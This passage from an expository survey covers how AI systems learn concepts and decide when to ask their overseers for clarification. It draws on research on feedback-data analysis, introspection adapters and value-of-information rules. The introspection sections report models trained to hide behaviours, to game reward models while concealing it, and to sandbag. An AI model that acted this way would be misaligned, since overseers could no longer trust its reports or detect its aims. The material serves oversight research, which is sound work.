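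Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires a unit to contain all the information about its concept but allows it to contain other information too. A unit could encode the entire picture and still meet the requirement. They add a penalty on $I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$, the information that unit $Z_j$ still carries about the picture $X$ once you know the concept's value $C_j$. For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls the unit towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, which limits how much the unit can vary with anything else. But the penalty depends on the training labels. If every black-winged bird in the training set is a crow, a unit meant to represent black wings could detect crows instead and still satisfy the penalty perfectly.

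The usual check on a unit's name is its accuracy on examples kept out of training, and this has the same weakness. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that relies on a spurious correlation can still score well on a skewed test set. The labels may also be poor. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on these models and found that 72 used the same bird collection, in which some attribute labels are noisy, missing or subjective. They propose testing on generated data, such as pictures of cartoon robots whose body parts the experimenter controls, so that a tester can make the cases that natural collections lack. Checking a description, like choosing a concept, requires examples that tell similar concepts apart, because only a black-winged bird that isn't a crow can separate "black wing" from "crow".

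Correct names are useful only if people can judge them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants. In one, people sorted ten emails into fraudulent and legitimate, and the model was wrong about two of them. People working alone were right 76% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw the model's answer and 83% for those who also saw which concepts it had detected, such as "time pressure". The last two figures do not differ significantly. On the emails the model got wrong, however, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. Over both studies, Bogani and colleagues found that concepts helped only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people changed them to see what happened.

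These participants judged whether an email contained time pressure. A concept query would ask whether time pressure should count as a sign of fraud, which is a different and perhaps harder judgement. Even with careful training, designers must also think of the concept in advance. For example, they would give a tank detector a "sunny day" unit only if they already suspected that the weather affected its results.

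### Names found afterwards

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a few active features, chosen so that it can rebuild the numbers from them. It doesn't need to be given a list of concepts. Allowing only a few active features pushes each one towards a single recognisable pattern, which a language model can then try to name.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the data used to teach language models what people like. Each item has a prompt, two answers and a person's vote for the better one. Developers train reward models on these votes, but the votes come without reasons, so a reward model can learn a preference nobody intended.

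Their method uses a separate model to turn each answer into 1,536 numbers and subtracts one list from the other. The autoencoder represents this difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of what the feature measures and negative when the second has more. To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs with high values and describes what most clearly separates the two answers. Doing this five times with different pairs gives five candidate descriptions.

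The next step is to test each description's fidelity. Another language model receives the description and 300 new pairs on which the feature is active. It marks each pair +1 if the description fits the first answer better, −1 if it fits the second better, and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. Movva and colleagues keep the best of the five descriptions and discard the feature if even that one does no better than chance.

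Even a weak correlation can beat chance: about 0.18 is enough with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features. Movva and colleagues report that most features get high-fidelity descriptions, especially in large datasets, but warn that a short description rarely captures a feature fully. An overseer who has to approve a feature should therefore see the fidelity score as well as the description. Because the 300 pairs come from the same dataset, the test can't distinguish between two descriptions that always coincide in that dataset.

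Together, the features capture much of what voters prefer. Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predicted votes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672 and a full reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's gain over guessing (the paper reports 67%). One dataset included people's own reasons for their votes, which the method never used. The written reason matched at least one of the four or so active features in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

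Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 47 of the features that best predicted votes. By their median rating, 41 were helpful and all 47 were clear. A fluent but false description could also score well, because the raters judged whether they understood a description and would want to look into it further. Only the fidelity test compares the description with the feature.

In votes from LMArena, a site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, the method found that the feature with the largest effect was one described as "refuses user's request". An answer with this feature won 31 percentage points less often than one without it, after allowing for length. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for the feature and found chatbots rightly refusing toxic requests while the other answer often supplied unsafe content. The visitors overwhelmingly chose the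 unsafe answer. Without reading the pairs, the result could have meant only that people dislike needless refusals. An earlier method, which asks a language model to read the votes and propose principles behind them, had missed the preference for unsafe answers.

They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other scores did not change significantly. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the original votes had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers. Much as in a concept query, people read a description of a learned preference, decided that it wasn't what they wanted and corrected it, although no model had asked them about it.

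Another of the features shows how an accurate description can mislead. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The examples suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to what the prompts asked. An overseer who saw only the description might conclude that the voters didn't care about the environment, though three-quarters of them called themselves centrist or left-leaning. "Dislikes sustainability" and "dislikes irrelevant remarks" both fit these votes, but they imply different votes on a question about, say, home insulation. An overseer therefore needs to see examples as well as the description.

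All of this describes the feedback data, so it shows what a reward model could learn from the votes, but a particular reward model may have learned something else. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders on a language model's own internal activity, but Movva and colleagues note that this takes tens of thousands of features rather than 32. No overseer could read a list that long, so something would have to choose which descriptions to show.

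### Models trained to describe themselves

Another approach is to ask the model what it has learned, but most models answer such questions badly. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to answer them using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model without changing its existing weights.

The researchers trained several hundred copies of one language model, each to have a different known behaviour. One copy played down fire risks, for example, and another introduced errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter on all the copies, so that any copy with the adapter attached would describe its own behaviour when asked. Next, they sampled reports from copies they had kept aside, had a language model score each report for accuracy, and trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports to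 invented ones.

The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. An automated investigator made ten guesses about each model. With the adapter as a tool, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter got a correct description at least once from 50 of the 56 models.

A harder case was a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. It had 52 such habits, and admitted 16 of them with the adapter but only 2 without. It never stated the aim behind them, which was to score well with reward models. This matters for concept queries because an overseer who saw those 16 habits might approve or correct them one at a time without judging the aim, which is what the query should be about.

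Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often produces reports of behaviours the model doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's training. In one test, they used two models that deliberately perform below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. With the adapter, these models reported some form of sandbagging in 33% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. A developer who thought there was a 50% chance that a model was sandbagging should therefore raise that estimate to only about 68% after one such report.

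Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter's success was hard to predict. On a model that worked French phrases into its English replies, the adapter produced a correct report for every prompt. On one that switched entirely to French after a secret marker, it produced no correct reports, and nearly every answer described a behaviour the model didn't have. An invented report is worse for an overseer than no report, because the overseer would have to judge a concept the model hasn't learned.

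Their alternative, the stabilised self-report adapter, trains a new adapter for each model from that model's own training data. It first records the model's internal activity just before it answers prompts from the training data, and again for ordinary prompts. The average difference gives a direction $v$ that should represent what the model learned. The adapter then trains on generic questions such as whether there is anything unusual about the model's replies, with the loss

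$$L_{\text{text}}+a\,L_{\text{behaviour}}+b\,L_{\text{mention}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the last two terms.

The first term, the ordinary loss for predicting text, keeps the answers in fluent English. The second pushes the model's activity $h$ towards the learned behaviour while it answers, until the cosine similarity between $h$ and $v$ reaches 0.2. The second term alone could make the model perform the behaviour, such as replying in French, instead of describing it. To prevent this, the third term uses pairs of texts, one that mentions a style in plain English and one that adopts it, and keeps the model's activity on the side of the texts that mention the style.

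Kutsyk and Zieliński compared the two adapters on seven models with hidden behaviours and one without. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers was right. The hit rate averaged 66% for the new adapter and 39% for the introspection adapter. Invented behaviours made up 29% of the new adapter's answers and 59% of the introspection adapter's. A language model scored the answers. When independent raters checked its labels, the reduction in invented behaviours was smaller, a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

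Since the new adapter learns from the training data, it might only be summarising them. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this with copies of the French-switching model saved at different points in its training. When the model had barely learned to switch languages, at most 8% of the questions produced a correct report. Once it had learned, more than half did. The reports therefore seem to reflect what the model has learned, at least for this behaviour.

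Both adapters are weakest at identifying when a model does something, which is the part of a report that matters most for a concept query. They can often get a model to describe what it does, but the circumstances it gives are often made up. For example, a model may correctly report that it switches to French but wrongly add that this happens when someone greets it in Spanish. A proxy concept differs from the intended one only in when it applies. The tank network outputs "tank" under both concepts, and the overseer needs to know whether it does so because of a tank or because of the sun. If a report gets the behaviour right and the trigger wrong, the overseer could approve the wrong concept.

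In most of these tests, researchers had also implanted the behaviour deliberately. An overseer is more likely to need descriptions of things a model picked up by accident. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 models that people had adapted from two base models, often for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured how much more or less readily each model complied with harmful requests than its base model did, across 13 categories such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then trained adapters to make the models report whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. Their own adapter processes the base model's activity and the change due to later training separately, whereas the earlier design adds them together.

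The table shows the percentage of correct reports for models that the adapters had not met in training.

| | Familiar categories, Qwen | Familiar categories, Gemma | New categories, Qwen | New categories, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Always the commonest answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Classifier reading internal activity | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
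| Earlier adapter design | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| New adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would get a third of the answers right. On new categories, the earlier design did worse than always giving the most common answer. The new adapter beat that baseline by eight points on one family of models and by one point on the other. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores do not show a clear practical advantage over a plain classifier, although an adapter can also write a fuller account of the change. The questions were also easier than an overseer's would be, because each one named the category to report on, whereas nobody had named the weather to the people who trained the tank network.

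For now, then, a self-report is a reason to investigate and should not go straight to an overseer. A developer could test it as Movva and colleagues test their descriptions, by using it to predict the model's behaviour on new examples and dropping it if the predictions fail. The examples could include some on which the rival concepts would lead to different behaviour.

### True examples that give a false picture

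A description should come with examples, but the examples can mislead if the learner chooses them. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call this *narrative bias*. They studied a form of active learning in which the learner picks an example, predicts its label and explains the prediction, and a person then corrects the label or the explanation. Over many rounds, the person forms an opinion of how well the learner is doing.

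Their example is a square of blue points with 25 small clusters of red points arranged in a grid. After about ten labelled examples, the learner has found a few of the red clusters and confidently classifies everything else as blue. It asks about the points where its predictions are uncertain, which lie around the clusters it has already found. Its predictions and explanations for those points are soon all correct. The person sees only correct answers and concludes that the learner works, although it has missed most of the red clusters. The learner has not detected those clusters, so it is not concealing them.

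The tank network could do the same. If it learned brightness but the concept's description is "contains a tank", it can show the overseer twenty photos of tanks in sunshine and twenty of empty woods under cloud. All forty will be correctly labelled, so each will give the overseer a reason to approve the wrong description.

Popordanoska and colleagues propose letting the person choose the examples, using a *global explanation* that summarises what the learner does everywhere, not just in the cases it asks about. Their prototype divides the data into ten groups and shows, for each one, a typical member, the learner's label and a short rule describing the group. The person looks for a group whose label seems wrong and supplies an example from it. For the tank network, one group might be vehicles under dark skies, labelled "no tank", which an overseer would notice immediately if the data included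 such photographs.

In Popordanoska and colleagues' experiment, active learning kept asking about points around the red clusters it had already found, while the new method found others. But a computer program simulated the person. In the favourable version, the program had the true labels, went to the group with the most mistakes and picked a misclassified point near the group's typical member. A real overseer would have to spot the bad group from its summary, and ten groups cannot show 25 red clusters separately. The researchers also ran a version in which the program picked groups at random, to represent someone who doesn't understand the summary.

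A global explanation also takes longer to read than a single example, and it can be too rough to show the mistake. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest letting the learner choose most of the examples and show the global explanation only occasionally, for instance when the person's corrections have stopped changing the model. The tank network would reach that point quickly, because the overseer would have nothing to correct.

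## Deciding whether to ask or to act

A model that has two candidate concepts and can describe both still has to decide whether to interrupt its overseer. If it asks every time, the overseer may stop reading the questions carefully. The simplest rules depend only on how uncertain the model is. Others also take into account how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble the question causes.

### Rules that look only at uncertainty

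The strictest rule is never to guess. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalizes this rule in a framework called KWIK. A KWIK learner receives one input at a time and either answers or outputs "I don't know", after which it receives the correct answer. A single wrong answer fails the whole run. A successful method must keep the chance of failure below a chosen level and output "I don't know" only a limited number of times, however long the run lasts.

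A learner can use a simple method to decide when to ask if the list of candidate concepts is finite and the answers it receives are always right. It keeps every candidate that fits the answers so far. If they all agree on a new input, it gives their shared answer. Otherwise it asks, then drops every candidate that got the input wrong. Each question removes at least one candidate, so a learner that starts with $|H|$ candidates asks at most $|H|-1$ questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he comes, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. With ten regulars there are 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the learner asks at most 89 questions, although 1,024 different groups could turn up.

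In Taylor and colleagues' version of the tank story, a KWIK learner would ask about a bright picture of an American tank. The guarantee holds even if an opponent picks the inputs, so it would still hold if the Soviets disguised their tanks, provided that the right concept was on the learner's list of candidates.

If the right concept is not among those the learner considers, the learner can be wrong without ever asking. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, studied a version that does not assume the right concept is included. Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of labels needed in this version can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for simple linear rules.

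A learner that never guesses may also need to ask an enormous number of questions. For example, the concept might be "all of these features are present", for some unknown selection from $n$ yes-or-no features. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most $n+1$ mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ questions. With 40 features, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second may need about a million questions.

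A *confidence threshold* is less strict. The model acts if the probability of its best candidate is at least some number, such as 0.9, and asks otherwise. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the candidates it rates at 90% turn out right 90% of the time, then with a threshold of 0.9 at most a tenth of the actions it takes without asking should be wrong. But models are often overconfident, like the tank classifier that assigned a probability of 99.97% to a wrong answer. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had five language models state their confidence at each step of shopping, household and website tasks. Stated confidence was systematically higher than the actual success rate under all three prompting methods. For GPT-5.1, the average gap was between 24 and 66 percentage points, depending on the method and the tasks.

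*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from past cases, so it doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Suppose someone has recorded which concept the overseer meant in each of 99 earlier requests. The model looks up the probability it gave to the intended concept each time and finds the tenth lowest, say 0.15. For a new request, it keeps every candidate with a probability of at least 0.15. If the new request is of the same kind as the old ones, the probability of its intended concept is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 (the 99 old ones and the new one), so that concept has a 90% chance of being in the set. The model acts if the set has one member and asks if it has more.

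*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model proposes several next steps. The robot asks a person for help if more than one step remains after filtering.

The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the old and new requests were equally likely to arrive in any order. Taylor and colleagues consider this only slightly weaker than assuming that all the data come independently from one source. The assumption fails when the overseer starts a new kind of project, or when the first tank appears under a dark sky. The 90% is also an average over all requests, so a model could meet it while misreading every request to delete something, if such requests were less than a tenth of the total.

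### What an answer is worth

None of these rules accounts for how much depends on the answer. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as essentially the special case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and a question carries a finite one. Most mistakes also carry a finite penalty, which the model can compare with the penalty for asking. Decision theorists worked out how to make this comparison in the 1960s, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied their method to language models that carry out tasks for people.

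Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability the model gives to the overseer having meant $\theta$, and let $U(\theta,a)$ be how good the action $a$ is if they did. Without asking, the best the model can expect is

$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

A question $q$ could get various answers $y$, and each would change the model's probabilities to some new set $b_y$. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the outcome of the model's decision after an answer, before the cost of asking:

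$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,V(b_y)-V(b)$$

The model should ask if this is more than the cost of the question.

Suppose an overseer tells an assistant to "clear out the archive". This could mean deleting the files (concept A) or moving them somewhere else (concept B), and the assistant gives these probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Acting rightly is worth 10, acting wrongly costs 100, asking costs 2 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant deletes the files now, it can expect

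$$0.8\times 10-0.2\times 100=-12$$

Moving them would be worth $-78$, so without asking, the assistant's best option is to do nothing. If the overseer's answer is always right, the assistant can ask and then act correctly, which gives $10-2=8$. The value of information is 10, and asking is the best choice.

Suppose the overseer misreads the question one time in ten. The answer will then be "delete them" 74% of the time, correctly in 72% of cases and wrongly in 2%. Deleting the files after this answer contributes $0.72\times10-0.02\times100=5.2$. The other 26% of the time the answer is "move them", but the assistant initially thought B unlikely, so the probability of B rises only to 69%. Moving the files would still be worth about $-24$, so the assistant should do nothing. Asking is therefore worth $5.2-2=3.2$.

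An assistant that obeyed every answer would do much worse, with an expected value of $0.9\times10-0.1\times100-2=-3$. After hearing "move them", the assistant could also ask again. This would be worth about 1.2 after subtracting the penalty for asking, if the second answer's errors were independent of the first's.

The stakes can reverse the decision even if the uncertainty stays the same. If a mistake costs only 5, deleting the files now is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times5=7$. Asking, with reliable answers again, is worth 8 if the question costs 2 and 6 if it costs 4, so it pays in the first case and not in the second. In general, if acting rightly is worth $g$, acting wrongly costs $m$ and a reliable answer costs $c$, asking beats acting when the chance of being wrong is more than

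$$\frac{c}{g+m}$$

If the penalty is 100 for a mistake and 2 for a question, the assistant should act without asking only if it is at least 98.2% sure. This threshold falls to 86.7% if the penalty for a mistake is 5, and to 73.3% if the penalty for a question also rises to 4. A fixed threshold of 90% would be too low for the first case and too high for the other two.

*Information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty about the intended concept after an answer, can also be a poor guide to whether to ask. Suppose the assistant knows that "clear out" means "delete" but not whether the overseer wants to save on storage or make searches faster. If both reasons are equally likely, a reliable answer provides one bit of information, the maximum for a question with two possible answers. But the answer has no value, because the assistant deletes the same files either way. The question about deleting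 or moving provides only 0.72 bits, because the assistant already thought A was more likely, but its value is 10. A model that ranked its questions by information gain would ask about the reason first. That order might still be sensible if the reason mattered for later tasks, but the calculation of value would then have to include those tasks.

### Thresholds and stakes in practice

Dong and colleagues compared the value-of-information rule with simpler rules in four kinds of task, including two games of yes-or-no questions. In one, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess was worth 1. In the other, it had to diagnose a patient with one of 15 conditions, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both games.

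Two games show how the stakes change the number of questions a model asks. With a 90% confidence threshold, the model asked 17 questions about an animal before correctly guessing that it was an alpaca. With the value-of-information rule, it made the same guess after eight questions, at 55% confidence. In the medical game, the model stopped after nine questions when using the threshold and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. With the value-of-information rule, it continued until question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation.

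Dong and colleagues chose these games as illustrations. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall scores for the two games combined. The right-hand columns show the best alternative at each cost, found by searching over thresholds and fixed numbers of questions.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative | What the best alternative was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | 90% threshold |
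| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | 90% threshold |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | 50% threshold |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | No questions |

The best alternative changed as the penalty for asking rose, so a developer using thresholds would have to tune them again for each penalty. The value-of-information rule needed no tuning and did better at the three lower penalties. At the two highest it did worse, and at 0.20 the model would have done better by never asking. A model with accurate probabilities would not lose on average by following the rule, because it would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty. The model tested must therefore have overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for animals and less so for diagnoses.

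They report that the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across all the tasks and costs they tested. The models chose among closed questions with a few possible answers, which makes the sum over answers much easier to compute than it would be in ordinary conversation.

### Asking as a move in a game

The archive example listed asking as one option beside deleting, moving and doing nothing. An *assistance game* makes this general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as a formal model in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define a version for conversations as

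$$\langle S,\{A^{\text{user}},A^{\text{agent}}\},T,\Theta,R,P_0\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible states, each of which combines the state of the world with the conversation so far. The two sets $A$ contain the actions available to the person and the machine, including messages. $T$ describes how each action changes the state. $\Theta$ is the set of intents the person might have, and $P_0$ gives the probability of each intent and of each starting state. $R$ is the reward, which is the value of the final state given the person's intent, minus penalties for the actions and messages along the way. Both players receive $R$, but only the person knows the true intent $\theta$.

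The definition contains no rule about when to ask, and a question is an action like any other. In the archive example, asking leaves the files alone, adds a message to the conversation and loses 2 units of reward. But the person's reply depends on their intent, so it changes the machine's probabilities and improves its next action. With reliable answers, the four possible first moves are worth $-12$ for deleting the files, $-78$ for moving them, 0 for stopping and 8 for asking, so the best strategy begins with a question. If a mistake loses 5 and a question loses 4, deleting the files is worth 7 and asking is worth 6, so the best strategy begins by deleting them. The person has a reason to answer truthfully because both players receive the same reward.

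The machine asks only because it is uncertain about $\theta$. If it gave deletion a probability of 1, no answer could change that probability, so it would never ask, however harmful a mistake might be. Its choice also depends on its model of how people respond. Once that model is fixed, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, a single-agent problem in which the machine must act well while part of the state stays hidden. If real people respond differently than the model predicts, the solution may be wrong for them. Other researchers have trained assistants inside such games or used the closely related off-switch game to study whether a machine would let a person turn it off.

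### Estimating the value with a language model

Nobody can solve this problem exactly when intents and messages are sentences, because there are too many possible sentences. REVOIR, a method Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a language model to estimate each part of the calculation and looks only one question ahead.

In their question-answering test, the language model begins each turn by proposing five readings of the request and scoring each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The rescaled scores serve as the probabilities $b(\theta)$. The model then drafts five possible questions. For each question, it writes the reply a user would give under each of the five readings. After each reply, it updates its scores, works out its response to the request, and rates how well that response suits the user. The weighted average of a question's ratings, minus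 a penalty for the messages, is the estimated value of asking it. The model rates its response without a question in the same way, and asks only if the best question scores higher.

One test used ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks such as making an omelette for breakfast. Each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score was the percentage of preferences that the finished meal satisfied. Given examples of some users' preferences, REVOIR scored 59% for those users and 56% for new ones. A model that other researchers fine-tuned to ask questions in these tasks scored 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

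Without the examples, REVOIR scored about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. The examples therefore account for only part of its lead over the fine-tuned model. Programs simulated the users in these tests, so a question that seemed harmless here might annoy a real person.

REVOIR can also allow for a user who corrects mistakes. Suppose the assistant moves deleted files to a recycle bin, so that the overseer can put a mistake right at a cost of 3. Acting at once is then worth

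$$0.8\times10+0.2\times(10-3)=9.4$$

which is more than the 8 it would get by asking. The overseer will object if the assistant has misunderstood, and a question beforehand would usually only confirm what it was going to do. If deletion is permanent, no correction can recover the files, and asking is again the better choice.

To test this, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran each method on ambiguous factual questions, with and without corrections. With a small model and a generous allowance for long messages, REVOIR asked an average of 5.6 questions when its first answer was final. When the simulated user could correct its answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. Under a rule that had the model ask until it was certain enough, allowing corrections raised the average from 3.9 questions to 9.9.

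A version that ranked questions by information gain produced answers almost as good as REVOIR's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the small model scored at most 0.553 with REVOIR and 0.540 with information gain, compared with 0.495 for answering at once and 0.619 for a model that had seen the correct answer. But the information-gain version asked up to nine questions, and the later ones brought no improvement. Simply prompting the small model to reason before each step gave 0.541 with 3.8 questions, so REVOIR's elaborate calculation improved the score only slightly. REVOIR had a clearer advantage with larger models, which asked very few questions when prompted this way and gave worse answers as a result.

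More reasoning didn't make the larger models ask more. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning settings above "low", and its answers did not steadily improve as its reasoning effort increased. The other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether they had understood the request. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that thinks for longer will notice when it should ask.

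Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could avoid asking which reading of a question the user meant by answering all of them. When someone asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, including REVOIR, partly because the scoring didn't penalise long answers. Covering every reading works for a question like this, but not when the readings require incompatible actions, such as deleting files and keeping them.

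REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can also undervalue asking. In the archive example with unreliable answers, asking has a value of 3.2 when calculated this way and 3.5 when the calculation allows for asking again after "move them". The difference is small here, but REVOIR would assign no value to a question that is useful only because of the follow-up it allows.

### Uncertainty that an overseer can resolve

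An assistant may be unsure that its next action will succeed even when the overseer's request is clear. If it is looking for a particular shirt among hundreds of similar ones, it may not know which listing matches. If the request was just "find me a shirt", it may be unsure because nobody mentioned a size or colour. Asking the overseer helps in the second case and probably not in the first, but a single confidence score could be low in both.

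Matsnev asked models to report the two separately. At each step, the model first rated *request uncertainty*, from 0 if the goal had exactly one correct interpretation to 1 if it lacked critical details. It then chose an action and gave its confidence in it. If request uncertainty was 0.5 or more, the model had to ask for clarification. For the test, Matsnev removed details from half of a set of shopping and household tasks, so that "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere".

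The score was F1, which combines the share of the model's requests for clarification that were justified with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked, and is high only when both are high. Averaged over five models, prompting for a single confidence score gave an F1 of 0.39 on the household tasks, and separating the two kinds of uncertainty raised it to 0.68. On the shopping tasks, F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.46.

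These are large improvements from a low starting point. A model that asked about every task would be justified half the time and would miss nothing, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The household result is only just above this, and the shopping result is well below it. The F1 for always asking overstates how good that policy is, because it ignores the burden of needless questions. But the models' accuracy was also low on the shopping tasks, at about 49%, which is no better than chance, compared with 68% on the household tasks.

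The threshold mattered a lot for some models. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's F1 on the household tasks from 0.64 to 0.07, because the model almost stopped asking, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.72 to 0.88. The extra self-assessment may also have distracted the models from the task. Average success across all benchmarks fell from 28.6% with one confidence score to 27.0% with two, and GPT-5.1's success on a set of realistic websites fell from 32% to 19%. Matsnev noticed that the models in failed runs often reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and then reasoned little about the action.

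A value-of-information calculation makes the same distinction without a special score. If no answer about the overseer's intent would change which listing the assistant buys, asking has no value, however unsure the assistant is. REVOIR assigns probabilities only to intents, so doubt about whether an action will work doesn't by itself make a question look useful. But the calculation depends on the model recognizing that a request is ambiguous, and results from the shopping tasks suggest it often doesn't.

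### When in a long task to ask

Besides asking now or acting without asking, an assistant on a long task can start work and ask later. Waiting may make the question unnecessary, for instance if the assistant opens the archive and finds a note about where the files should go. But the answer can also come too late. If the assistant has already deleted half the files when it learns that the overseer wanted to keep them, it can save only the other half.

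Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express the second effect as a limit on the value of an answer at time $t$:

$$\text{VoI}_d(t)\le \text{VoI}_d(0)\,\big(1-C_d(t)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the kind of missing information, and $C_d(t)$ is the share of actions so far that depended on it. They expected this share to rise quickly if the goal is unclear, because the goal affects nearly everything the assistant does. If the assistant doesn't know which data source to use, only some of its steps should depend on the answer.

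Their experiments in May 2026 measured this directly on 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information. They supplied it partway through, in a message that read like an afterthought from the user. The models couldn't ask for it, so the results show how much an answer helped at each point, not whether a model would have known to ask. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The percentages show how far through the task the information arrived, relative to the number of steps the model usually took with full instructions.

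| Missing information | Never missing | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

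In the tool-use tasks, which took 6 to 20 steps, learning the goal early helped almost as much as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway. But in these tasks that information was worth only three percentage points by the 30% mark, and each row of results covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model.

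They also conclude that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. The code-repair results contradict this, since even an answer 90% of the way through did better than no answer. This may be because a model can often rewrite code after learning that it misunderstood the goal. Some of the code-repair tasks also took only one step, so the information arrived at the same time in all five conditions and timing could not affect the result. A third set of tasks, set in a simulated company, showed no clear effect because the models rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

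In a separate test, three models each ran 100 of these office sessions and could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the tool-use results are a guide, questions this late would have recovered little when the goal was unclear. The CoinRun agent's requests for help also mostly came too late.

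## Choosing what to ask and in what form

The assistant that had to clear out the archive needed to ask only one obvious question, because the instruction had two readings. When there are more possible readings, a model also has to choose which of them its question should distinguish. It can name them, show an example, ask the overseer to compare two results, ask about a single feature, or ask an open question. The most informative question in theory may be one that people often answer wrongly.

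### Four concepts and several ways to ask

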